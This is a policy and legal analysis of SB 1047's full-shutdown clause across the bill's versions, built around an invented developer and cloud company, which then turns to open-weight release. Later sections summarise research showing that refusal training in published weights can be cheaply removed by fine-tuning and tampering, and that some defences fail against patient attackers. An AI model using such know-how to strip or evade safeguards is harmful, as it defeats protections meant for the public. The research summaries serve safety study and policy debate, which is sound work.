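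Ari Kagan, who spoke for another sponsor at the town hall, defended acting before release by arguing that criminal law comes too late for some risks. If the state waits to jail someone after a catastrophe, he said, "the train has already left the station". Frazier later asked Wiener whether Llama 3.1 called for stricter treatment of open models. Wiener said he supported open source and did not want to ban it, but would not exempt it from testing because it could also bring safety risks.

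This division makes sense because a company cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so the law has to concentrate on what happens before publication. Preventing a dangerous release also protects the public better than ordering a recall that nobody can carry out.

But it does not fully answer Mowshowitz's objection. Wiener wrote in May that developers had to take reasonable steps to reduce catastrophic risk, not eliminate it. A model could pass careful tests and still prove dangerous a year later, after users found better ways to modify it or connect it to other tools. The developer could then shut down a hosted model, but nobody could shut down a published one. To close that gap, the state would have had to make the test before release so strict that developers could publish only models they were almost certain would stay safe, which would have kept some open models from being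 released.

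## What the shutdown clause said in each version of the bill

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve texts of SB 1047, from the version Wiener introduced to the final one. They contain four different definitions of full shutdown. The shutdown requirement itself barely changed, so the definition determined which copies of a model a developer had to be able to stop.

An invented example makes the four definitions easier to compare. A developer called Larch trains a covered model and publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the files. Larch keeps one copy on its own servers, where it runs a chatbot. Nimbus, a cloud company with very large data centres, downloads the files and sells access to the model to its own customers. A million other people download the model and run it on their own machines. The critics' argument holds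 if the bill would have required Larch to be able to shut down Nimbus's copy or any one of the million others.

| Wording | Operative words | Literal reading | Reading in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (in the bill from 7 February until 5 June) | All copies on devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | Every copy that anyone outside government holds | Copies on machines the developer owns or rents |
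| Early June (5 June) | Devices of "a nonderivative model developer" or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences | The developer's copies, plus copies on large clouds unless the exception applies | The developer's copies |
| Late June (20 June) | "Any of the following": training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Every unmodified copy, or else nothing more than the training run | The training run and the developer's copies |
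| August (final text) | "All of the following": training, and the model and derivatives if "controlled by a developer" | The training run and copies that any developer controls | The training run and the copies of the developer that trained the model |

### The original wording: "a person"

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, already had the definition that appears in the 8 and 16 April versions. Legislators struck out those words in the 5 June version, so the bill the Senate passed on 21 May still had the original definition.

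Under this wording, a full shutdown meant stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". That included any device "remotely provided by agreement", such as a rented server. A derivative model could be a modified or unmodified copy of the model, or the model combined with other software. The bill expressly excluded only "entirely independently trained" models, so a version of Larch's model that somebody had retrained at great expense could still have counted as a derivative.

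The California Legislature's 8 April text defined a person as an individual, a company, an association or "any other nongovernmental organization", which covers almost anyone outside government. Taken literally, this meant Larch had to be able to stop its own chatbot, Nimbus's service and the million downloaded copies but, oddly, not a copy on a state agency's computer.

A phrase elsewhere in the bill gives this reading some support. The same list of duties required the developer to prevent the weights from escaping "the developer's custody". The shutdown definition doesn't use that phrase, and courts often presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in one statute.

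But the literal reading makes much of the definition redundant, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave words without effect. Practically every computer is in somebody's custody, control or possession. If "a person" meant anyone, the phrase would have excluded little except government machines, and the drafters would have had no reason to add rented servers, which always belong to somebody. Both phrases make sense if "a person" is whoever has to carry out the shutdown, because the definition then covers that person's own machines and any rented ones. American courts use nearly the same phrase, "possession, custody, or control", for the documents that a party to a lawsuit must hand over, and there it refers only to that party's documents.

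The drafters probably wrote "a person" instead of "the developer" because operators of large computing clusters also had a shutdown duty, and one definition had to cover both groups. When legislators replaced "a person" on 5 June, they named only developers and cluster operators.

Developer control was therefore the better reading from the start. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, went further and stated that earlier versions of the bill "unambiguously" required it. The April version was not that clear, because its definition never mentions the developer and readers can only infer developer control from the surrounding text. The inference is a good one, but a company about to spend more than $100 million on a training run would want more certainty.

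### The exemption that lifted the duty

Until June, the shutdown duty for a covered model ended once the developer obtained what the bill came to call a limited duty exemption. If Larch obtained one, it no longer needed to be able to shut the model down, so whether it could publish did not depend on the meaning of "a person" in the definition.

The exemption was for models without a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to help people cause a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Legislators relaxed the terms twice. The introduced bill called the exemption a "positive safety determination" and required every developer to assess whether it could make one. The 16 April text changed the name and made the assessment optional. Until June, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might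 come close to having one. From 5 June, it needed only to give "reasonable assurance" on both points, which the Legislature specified did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

Before training a model, a developer could seek the exemption by comparing it with an existing one. The planned model qualified if it would score lower than the existing model on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable in general. The existing model had to be either one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or one that already had an exemption. This suited companies following the leaders, but a company training the most capable model in the world would have had nothing suitable to compare it with.

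That company could still apply the test after training. A developer that had started without an exemption had to test the finished model to find out whether it qualified. The California Chamber of Commerce overlooked this when it called the exemption a catch-22. Larch could have built a shutdown system for its own machines, trained the model privately, tested it, certified the result and only then published the weights. The shutdown duty would have ended before any outside copies existed.

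So even on the literal reading of "a person", the spring texts would have banned open release only for covered models whose developers could not certify them as safe. Certification was demanding for open models, because the test took into account later fine-tuning by outside experts and also required "a reasonable margin for safety". A developer could reasonably have feared that its best models would fail.

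A developer that honestly but wrongly claimed the exemption before training would have stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. If Larch had published the weights in the meantime, it could have stopped its own chatbot, but on the literal reading it could no longer have met the shutdown duty. A cautious developer would therefore have waited for the test results before publishing.

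The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June. The bill assumed that models above a certain size were inherently risky, and the committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), argues that it "makes little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". After that change, testing a model could no longer exempt its developer from the shutdown duty. Whether a developer could publish a covered model without breaching that duty now depended entirely on the definition of full shutdown.

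### Early June: cloud companies and public licences

The 5 June text replaced "a person" with two narrower groups. A full shutdown now covered devices in the custody, control or possession of "a nonderivative model developer", meaning a company that had made an original model and not a copy or adaptation of one, or of a person that operated a computing cluster. A computing cluster had to have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform the 10^26 operations that made a model a covered model in

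10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Few companies operate clusters that large. Most of the million people who downloaded Larch's model would have been neither original developers nor cluster operators, so the definition did not cover the copies on their own computers.

The definition did not expressly limit Larch's duty to Larch's own devices. Because Nimbus operated a computing cluster, a literal reading still required Larch to be able to stop the model on Nimbus's machines, including copies that downloaders ran on servers rented from Nimbus. The definition more likely meant that each party had to be able to stop the copies on its own devices, but the drafters had again left readers to work out which party had to stop which copies.

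A second sentence in the definition removed most of the difficulty. A full shutdown did not include stopping a covered model if somebody had received access to it under a licence that the licensor did not hand out at its own discretion and whose terms the two sides did not negotiate separately.

The Apache licence on Larch's model meets both conditions, because Larch does not choose who may accept it and nobody negotiates the terms. Nimbus received its copy under the same terms as everyone else, so the exception covered Nimbus too. If Larch had chosen Nimbus as a business partner and negotiated a contract, the exception would not have applied, and on the literal reading Larch would have needed a way to stop Nimbus's copy.

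The exception was harder to apply to other kinds of open release. Meta decided which researchers could have the first LLaMA model in 2023, which looks like discretion. Its licence for Llama 3 gave most users permission automatically, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta, which could refuse. Under a licence like that, the exception would have covered most copies of a model but not those held by a few very large companies.

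The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted" and "altogether insufficient". The complaint about clarity was fair, because a reader had to work out that full shutdown did not include stopping a model whose licence was neither discretionary nor negotiated, and the sentence did not mention open-source or published models. The Chamber's complaint, as the committee printed it, also misquotes the clause, with "not created by the licensor" where the bill had "not granted". This omits the key issue of whether the licensor chose its licensees.

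The exception may also have covered too much, because the drafters tried to identify open release by the kind of contract involved, although the dispute was about who could turn off the machines. People who use Larch's chatbot accept standard, non-negotiable terms that Larch offers to everyone. If those terms counted as a licence, the exception would have released Larch from the duty to be able to stop its own chatbot, the only copy that both sides agreed the duty should cover. A court would probably have rejected that result as absurd.

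### Late June: "a covered model"

The committee dropped the licence exception along with the rest of the definition. Its analysis for the 18 June hearing contains the replacement, and the amended bill appeared two days later. A full shutdown now meant bringing to a stop "any of the following":

1. A training run that produces a covered model.
2. "A covered model", with no condition attached.
3. Derivatives of a covered model, if "controlled by a developer".

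The phrase "controlled by a developer" made explicit what readers had previously had to infer, but the drafters attached it only to derivatives. Andreessen Horowitz based its August objection on the words "a covered model", which lacked that condition and which it took to mean the model wherever it ran. This argument was reasonable, because when a list puts a condition on one item but not on the item above, courts usually assume that the drafters intended the difference. On the firm's reading, Larch had to be able to stop Nimbus's copy and the million downloads, and the critics' argument was as strong as it had been in April.

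The main difficulty for that reading is the definition of a derivative, which began with "an unmodified copy of a covered model". Nimbus's files are an unmodified copy, and so are the million downloads until somebody changes them. They therefore counted as derivatives, which the third item included only if a developer controlled them. If "a covered model" included the same copies without that condition, the limit in the third item would have had no effect on unmodified copies. The rule would also have been strange, because Larch would have had to be able to stop a download in its original, tested state, but not one from which somebody had stripped the safety training.

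Another of the committee's amendments shows that it did regard identical copies as derivatives. The 5 June text exempted derivative models from most of the bill's requirements. The committee noticed that a developer could copy its finished model onto other machines and claim that the copy was only a derivative. This loophole existed only if exact copies counted as derivatives, and the committee closed it by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

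Andreessen Horowitz could have answered that a computer file has no original. Running a model copies its weights from storage into memory, and moving it to a chatbot's servers makes more copies. If all of these are derivatives, it is hard to see what "a covered model" would describe. The phrase might therefore refer to the model in general, wherever it exists, as "the novel" can refer to a work rather than a particular copy.

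However, "a covered model" can be read more narrowly to mean the set of weights that the developer has when training ends, with "derivative" meaning the copies that people make from it. The phrase then only ensures that the duty covers the developer's own master version. The firm's reading was possible but weaker. The narrower reading is inelegant, but it gives every item in the list some effect, avoids the strange rule about modified copies, and agrees with the committee's stated aim of excluding derivatives outside the developer's control.

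The word "any" also allowed a much weaker reading. If a full shutdown meant stopping *any* of the three things, a developer could have argued that stopping one was enough. Larch could then have met the duty by being able to halt a training run, even if it couldn't turn off its chatbot. The committee plainly intended more than that, given its remark about rogue models. Still, the definition could be read this way, as well as to require a developer to be able to stop copies held by a million strangers.

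### August: control for the model and its derivatives

The California Legislature's final text corrected both faults. A full shutdown now meant stopping "all of the following": any training run for a covered model, the model itself if it was "controlled by a developer", and its derivatives on the same condition. Changing "any" to "all" made the duty stricter, because a developer could no longer claim that stopping training was enough. The words "controlled by a developer" also narrowed the duty by replacing the phrase on which Andreessen Horowitz had relied.

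Legislators seem to have added the control condition in one of the bill's last two amended versions, dated 19 and 22 August, at most nine days before the Assembly voted. The firm was still objecting to the unqualified wording when it wrote to Wiener on 2 August, when the current version was that of 3 July. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, summarised the 3 July text using the categories that the June amendments had introduced, "covered models" and "covered model derivatives". The houses passed the 22 August version without further changes.

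The change to the shutdown clause was a small part of a large package of amendments. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* said the June amendments addressed open-source developers' concerns about shutdown, and called the removal of a planned state agency the biggest change in August.

After the repair, the clause covered models and derivatives only if the developer controlled them, so it no longer mattered which category a copy belonged to. This helped because the final definition of a derivative contained an apparent drafting slip. It described a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that *exceeds* $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that a start-up had fine-tuned for $50,000, although that copy might still have qualified as one combined with other software. If the slip had appeared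 alongside the late June definition of full shutdown, critics could have argued that such a copy was still "a covered model" and that Larch had to be able to stop it. Under the August wording, Larch had no such duty unless it controlled the copy.

One ambiguity remained, because the definition referred to copies controlled by "a developer", while the bill's duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting referred to copies controlled by "the developer". If Nimbus has also trained a covered model, it is a developer too, and its copy of Larch's model is literally "controlled by a developer". This is the same problem as in the April version, but with a much smaller group of people. The scenario is plausible because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all run large clouds and train large models.

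A court would have had little reason to accept that reading. The bill placed the duty on the developer that was about to train the model, and it required that same developer to be able to enact the shutdown. The natural meaning of "a developer" in the definition is therefore the company carrying out the shutdown. The opposite reading would also have made Larch's compliance depend on whether Nimbus had trained some unrelated model. If a court had accepted it anyway, Larch would have been as badly off as in April, because a single copy it could not stop would have put it in breach.

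### What "controlled" would have meant

The final text defines about seventeen terms, including "person" and "fine-tuning", but not "controlled". The earlier drafts didn't define control either, but they also used the related words "custody" and "possession" and expressly included rented servers. The committee removed all of these in June, so only the word "controlled" distinguished Larch's chatbot from everybody else's copies.

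A court would have needed a test of control that did not depend on whether a shutdown system already existed. Defining control as the ability to stop a copy would be circular, because Larch would only have to be able to stop the copies it could already stop. Every developer would comply automatically, even one that had built no shutdown system. Control could instead depend on who runs the machines or who has the legal right to decide whether the model keeps running.

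For most copies, the result is the same under each of these tests. Larch runs the chatbot's servers and decides whether the chatbot continues. If it rented the servers from Nimbus, it would still decide what ran on them, so removing the phrase about rented devices probably made no difference. Larch doesn't run the million downloaders' machines or have any say in what they do with the model. The Apache licence describes its permission as irrevocable, so Larch could not withdraw it from users who kept to the terms.

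The tests can produce different results under other licences. Meta's Llama 3 licence allowed Meta to end the agreement with a user who broke its terms, and the user then had to delete the model. This right was much narrower than a power to stop a model whenever a safety problem appears, because most users would never break the terms and Meta would have no right to order them to stop. A lawyer could still argue that it gave Meta some legal control over the user's copy. Courts have disagreed on a similar point when deciding which documents a party to a lawsuit "controls". Some ask whether the party has a legal right to obtain the documents, and others ask whether it can obtain them in practice.

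The rest of the bill supports a practical test of control. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the same phrase in several other duties. A developer had to protect the derivatives it controlled against unauthorised access and unsafe modification, make sure that employees and contractors working on them followed its safety plan, and report safety incidents affecting them within 72 hours of learning of them. A company can do these things for models that it or its contractors run, but it cannot secure the computers or supervise the staff of unrelated users. Courts normally give a word the same meaning throughout a statute, so these duties are good evidence of what "controlled" meant in the shutdown definition.

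The bill's supporters had reached the same conclusion in their August summary. A court could have found the summary persuasive, but it was not part of the bill, and legislators could have settled the question by adding its explanation to the definition. The final text also required courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Since the main purpose was public safety, the attorney general could have cited that requirement to argue for a broader meaning of control. That argument might have helped in a borderline case, but it could hardly have stretched "controlled by a developer" to include computers that the developer had no access to.

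The bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue guidance by 1 January 2027 that described developers' duties more specifically. This might have supplied some of the missing detail. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, but it could not have changed the definition.

The uncertain case is a negotiated partnership in which Larch gives Nimbus a copy under a private contract, Nimbus runs it on its own machines, and the contract allows Larch to order a halt at any time. The early June text would at least have denied Larch the licence exception, because the parties had negotiated the deal. Under the August text, the answer depends on whether a contractual right to order a halt amounts to control. Larch could address that uncertainty in the contract, for instance by requiring Nimbus to stop the model promptly on request. Larch would not control copies that people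 download under a public licence on either test, because it has no power over their machines and no contractual right to order them to stop.

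## Whether court orders or cloud shutdowns could reach open models

A start-up might avoid building on a model that somebody could turn off, even if the law did not require the developer to shut down other people's copies. This worry is narrower than the claim that SB 1047 would have banned open models, because it concerns the people who use those models rather than the companies that publish them.

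In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill…*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) gave the best-known version of this concern. She described the kill switch as a way to shut a program down at any time. She wrote that developers would hesitate to write code and collaborate if they feared that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted". She was especially worried about universities, where students learn from open-weight models and have far less data and computing power than large companies. Kohler noted that she was reportedly developing an AI start-up. Four days before her article, Andreessen Horowitz had warned that start-ups relying on covered models "may suddenly lose access" if the attorney general had a developer shut one down.

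Li's fear that somebody would recall downloaded files is hard to reconcile with the argument that the bill was a ban, which starts from the fact that nobody can recall them. A researcher who already has the weights on a university computer has little reason to fear remote deletion. Li also conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, though she expected that to change if public investment grew.

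The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the kill switch requirement did not apply to open-source models once they had left the developer's control. That addresses the worry about developers, but courts and cloud companies might also have stopped a model. The table shows what Larch, the invented developer that publishes a covered model, and Nimbus, the cloud company, could each have done under the final text.

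| Who could stop the model | When | A download on a private machine | Another firm's copy on a cluster rented from Nimbus | A product that uses Larch's hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | Whenever it chose, or under the conditions in its safety plan | Keeps running | Keeps running | Stops |
| A court, if the attorney general sued Larch | After a violation, if the court thought an injunction justified | Keeps running | Keeps running | Stops if the order covers the service |
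| Nimbus | The bill set no condition | Keeps running | Stops | Stops only if Larch runs the service on Nimbus's machines |

### When the developer turns off its own service

If Larch switched off its servers, every product that sends them requests would fail at once. Larch could do this without SB 1047, and customers of hosted models already risk a supplier retiring a model, raising its price or going bankrupt. The bill would have required Larch to be able to stop promptly and to write down the conditions for doing so.

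The California Legislature's final text also required Larch to publish its safety plan, with redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. A start-up could therefore have read at least some of the conditions before choosing the model. Under the 3 July text, which was current when Li and Andreessen Horowitz wrote, Larch would have sent the plan only to a state agency. In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that a successor bill, SB 53, require developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model they controlled.

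In August 2024, legislators amended the bill to require developers carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined this as systems whose failure would seriously weaken California's security, economy, public health or safety. If a hospital network used Larch's service to direct ambulances, Larch would have had to consider that risk, and might have warned the hospitals first or cut off their access last. But the clause did not forbid the shutdown or entitle anyone to notice or compensation, and it would not have helped a start-up that used the model for a writing assistant.

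A shutdown would also have stopped some modified models. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council told GZERO Media that the bill's approach to derivative models could "materially impact the commercial viability of foundation models", the general-purpose models on which others build. His concern applies to the common arrangement in which a customer pays to fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers, but not to downloaded models. Larch would have controlled the fine-tuned version on its servers and needed to be able to shut it down.

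A firm that feared an interruption could have protected itself by downloading the weights and running its own copy. The shutdown requirement would have given such firms a reason to prefer open models over hosted ones, the opposite of what Li predicted.

### When a court orders a shutdown

To get a shutdown order, the attorney general would have had to sue, prove a violation and persuade a judge that stopping the model was the right remedy. Legislators rewrote the rules for such cases twice during the summer.

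| Text | Shutdown and deletion orders | Penalties of up to 10% and 30% of training compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Deletion only after harm or an imminent threat; shutdown without that condition for violations from 2026 | Any violation from 2026 |
| 3 July | Both only for a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat | Any violation from 2026 |
| Final | Neither named; a general power to grant injunctions, with no stated harm condition | Violations from 2026 that caused harm or an imminent threat |

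"Harm" in these clauses meant death, bodily injury, property damage, or theft. This was a much lower threshold than the bill's "critical harm", since property damage of any amount would have been enough.

The 5 June text let a court grant injunctions and order a model's deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but it listed "an order for the full shutdown of a covered model" in a separate paragraph without that limit. For violations before 2026, a court could order a shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat, which implies that later violations needed no such threat. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless told members that a shutdown order also required harm or imminent risk. Legislators amended the bill to match that description on 3 July.

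Li's fear of deletion had some basis, because the July text allowed a court to order a developer to delete a model. But it limited these orders to "the covered model and any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the orders didn't extend to copies outside the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz quoted the power to order shutdown or deletion but left out the requirement of harm or imminent threat. Its warning about lost access was sound for start-ups that used a developer's hosted service, but not for those that ran their own copies.

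In August, legislators deleted the references to shutdown and deletion, along with the harm condition and the limit to copies the developer controlled. Courts could still grant "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief they thought appropriate. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, presented this as a simplification. He wrote that under existing California law, a court grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would be "high but reachable when truly necessary".

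His account probably overstates the legal bar. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court set the test for temporary orders before trial when a law expressly lets the government seek an injunction. If the government shows that it will probably win, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A defendant can overcome that presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, which a company facing the closure of its main product could often do. Judges also try to tailor orders to the violation. If Larch had failed to publish its safety plan, the obvious remedy would have been an order to publish it. Still, the August amendments, which the sponsors offered as concessions, removed a written protection against shutdown orders and left developers to rely on judges' restraint.

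Even a broad order against Larch would have had little effect on copies already downloaded. A court could have told Larch to close its service, stop training and take the weights off its website. But an injunction ordinarily binds only the defendant, its employees and agents, and people who knowingly help it disobey. A university running its own copy for its own research is none of these. The university also would not have violated SB 1047, because merely running a published model would not have made it a developer.

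The order could still have discouraged new projects. Larch might have been unable to publish corrected versions, and newcomers would have had to find the files on another site. Customers and insurers might have avoided a product based on a model that a judge had found dangerous. This is the most plausible form of Li's argument, but the finding of danger would have been the deterrent whether or not the model had a shutdown switch.

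### What the penalties would have been

The attorney general could also have sought civil penalties, which the bill based on the market price of the computing used to train the model. If Larch had used $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been:

- **First violation:** 10% × $100 million = $10 million
- **Each later violation:** 30% × $100 million = $30 million

These were maximum penalties, and courts could also have awarded damages. Andreessen Horowitz called the penalties "massive" in early August, when they could in theory have applied to a late report that harmed nobody. The final text limited them to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

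That change also limited what a developer could lose if a court read the shutdown clause more broadly than its defenders did. If a judge had decided, against the better reading, that Larch needed to be able to stop Nimbus's copy, Larch would have been in breach from the start. But it would have owed no percentage penalty unless the breach led to harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could still have asked for an injunction.

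### When a cloud company stops a customer's machines

Nimbus had its own shutdown duty, the only one of the three routes that could have stopped an open-weight copy held by another firm. The 5 June text required operators of computing clusters to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The committee's amendments instead required them to be able to shut down resources that a large customer was using "to train or operate" its models. The committee's summary mentioned only training and left out the extension to models already in use. The final text kept the words "train or operate".

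The bill would have required cloud companies to be able to shut customers down, but once the reference to an emergency was gone, it did not specify when they should do so. Nimbus would therefore have followed its contracts, its own judgement or a court order. Cloud companies can already cut off customers who do not pay or who break the terms of service, and the bill would have ensured that they could do so quickly for their largest customers. Unlike Larch, Nimbus would have had no express duty to consider critical infrastructure before a shutdown.

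Most firms would have been too small to be affected. The duty arose only when a customer used "compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model". The bill did not set a period, and any computer could perform 10^26 operations eventually, so the phrase makes sense only for a realistic training time. A leading AI processor of 2024 could perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. A start-up renting a server with eight of them would have needed

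10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^15) ≈ 1.25 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 400 years

To finish in 90 days, a customer would need about 13,000 processors working at full theoretical speed, and considerably more in practice. Start-ups and university groups running a published model for themselves would rarely rent nearly that many.

But many of them might depend on a company that did. Suppose a firm rents 20,000 processors from Nimbus, loads Larch's model and several smaller open models, and sells access to thousands of start-ups. Nimbus would have needed the ability to stop those machines, and stopping them would have stopped all the start-ups' products. The clause referred to "models under the customer's control", without limiting them to covered models. Read that way, it could have affected an open model as small as Llama 3.1 405B, which the rest of the bill did not regulate.

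The final definition of full shutdown is an argument against that reading, because it included only the training of covered models and copies "controlled by a developer". A firm that merely runs other companies' models is not a developer under the bill, so on a strict reading Nimbus would have had nothing of that firm's to shut down. The word "operate" would still have some effect on this reading, because customers that had trained covered models might also run them on rented machines. However, the clause applied to "any resources" used to operate a customer's models, which suggests that legislators meant to include every large customer. A cautious cloud company would have prepared for the broader reading, although its fines for getting this wrong were small compared with a developer's. They were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total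 for related violations.

If Nimbus cut off the firm with 20,000 processors, the firm would still have the weights, or could download them again. It could load them at another cloud company and resume service, though finding that many processors might take weeks, and it might lose customers in the meantime. A start-up that depended on the firm could move sooner by renting a single server large enough to run the model.

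## Whether other parts of the bill would have discouraged open release

The words "controlled by a developer" kept other people's copies out of the shutdown requirement, but four other duties in the final text, as LegiPlex reproduces it, concerned the model or its derivatives wherever they ran. The table shows what Larch, the invented developer, could have done about each duty while publishing its weights, and what would have required keeping the model on its own servers.

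| Duty | Possible with published weights | Possible only with hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Leave dangerous material out of the training data; train the model to refuse | Block requests, close accounts, correct a weakness for every user |
| Test for the risks of changes after training | Modify a private copy as an attacker might, then test it | Restrict the changes that customers can make |
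| Take reasonable care that harms can be attributed to the model, "to the extent reasonably possible" | Add a watermark; keep a reference copy for comparison | Keep logs that link each output to an account |
| Do not release the model if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Decide before publishing; later, take down the download page | Withdraw the model from everyone |

This gave critics an argument that still applied after the shutdown clause was fixed. Brooks, writing the day after the final amendments, treated the shutdown capability as a feature of "earlier drafts" and objected chiefly to a duty to protect models against misuse and modification. He quoted the cybersecurity duty, which applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled, but his objection also fits the general duty of reasonable care, which had no such limit.

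### Releasing a model and deploying it

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, written for the AI lab Answer.AI, Howard (2024) argued that lawmakers should distinguish between releasing a model and deploying it, which the bill treated alike. Releasing a model means giving other people its weights and code. Deploying it means building and running a system that uses them, as OpenAI did when it used its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

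Howard reasoned that weights are only a list of numbers and can do no harm until somebody runs them in a system. The system's operator can check inputs and outputs, have a person review decisions and offer appeals. A developer that releases weights can't make anyone else take these steps, and other people can change the model's behaviour with little extra training. Howard gave the example of Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B fine-tuned for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. It gave quite different answers from the original about Taiwan and the detention camps in Xinjiang. He concluded that developers could not release a model at all if they first had to show that it was safe. He proposed regulating deployed systems, including those a company uses internally, but not the release of models.

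When Howard wrote in June 2024, the bill defined an AI model as something that generates outputs able to influence its surroundings. He doubted that this covered a base model, which only predicts missing words. He later added a note saying that, according to information from the Assembly privacy committee, the definition was an error and was meant for systems. The final text still applied to models. It barred developers both from using a dangerous covered model and from making one available to the public.

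Howard's distinction explains why a hosted provider has more ways to comply, but it is less convincing as a basis for law. Someone who used a published model to attack a power grid would be the deployer, and would be unlikely to obey rules about deployment. A law that ignored release would place no duty on the company that supplied the weights, even if the company knew the model was dangerous. Howard also assumed that a developer would have to prove its model safe, but the final text required reasonable care against unreasonable risks. Whether a publisher could meet that standard depends partly on whether he is right that safeguards belong in systems and cannot be built into models.

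### Whether safeguards in published weights last

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. In 2024, people could remove those refusals from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Two years later, it still cost only about $1,200 to do the same to GLM-5.3, a much more capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026).

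Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had hardened, against nine kinds of tampering. They looked for the most damaging version of each attack that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, since a model that has lost most of its knowledge is less useful to a criminal. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with harmful requests. The 21 models had at most about 8 billion parameters, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

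A defence that works in one test can also fail against a more patient attacker. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defences to four models and retrained each combination on harmful examples at three learning rates, which made

6 × 4 × 3 = 72 runs

In all 72 cases, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The defences generally failed, although one kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks damaged the model's other abilities. But the developer has to choose a defence before publishing the weights, and an attacker can then study them and decide how long to train.

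Leaving knowledge out of a model works better than training it to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing and did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood attacks that combined supplying such information with retraining.

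Moonshot tried a related approach with a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026, The Next Web) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from training because it was going to publish the weights. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts, so the failure rate doubled. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot's Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned.

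These results support much, but not all, of Howard's claim. A publisher can build some protection into the weights by controlling what the model learns, but it can't rely on refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the real-world effectiveness of such protections as a key gap in the evidence. A court applying SB 1047 would therefore have had good reason to ask how dangerous Larch's model would be with its safeguards removed.

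### Testing for changes that others might make

Larch's safety plan had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning the model, connecting it to tools and removing its safeguards. The plan also had to consider whether somebody could use the model to help create another dangerous one.

OpenAI showed that a company can run such tests before publishing weights when it released its gpt-oss model in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained private copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave the biology version a web browser and trained the other on security contests. Both performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in those fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b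 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reported that, on most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well.

Larch could have followed the same procedure. But gpt-oss passed because even a skilled attacker could not raise its capabilities to the danger level, so its result is not evidence that safeguards would have contained a more capable model. gpt-oss was also far below the bill's computing threshold, and a covered model might fail the same test.

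Larch would also have had to decide how determined an attacker to imagine. Somebody who fine-tuned its model above the bill's computing and $10 million thresholds became the developer of the result. Below that level, Larch remained responsible for taking reasonable care over the derivative. For a model that only just exceeded 10^26 operations, the fine-tuning threshold was

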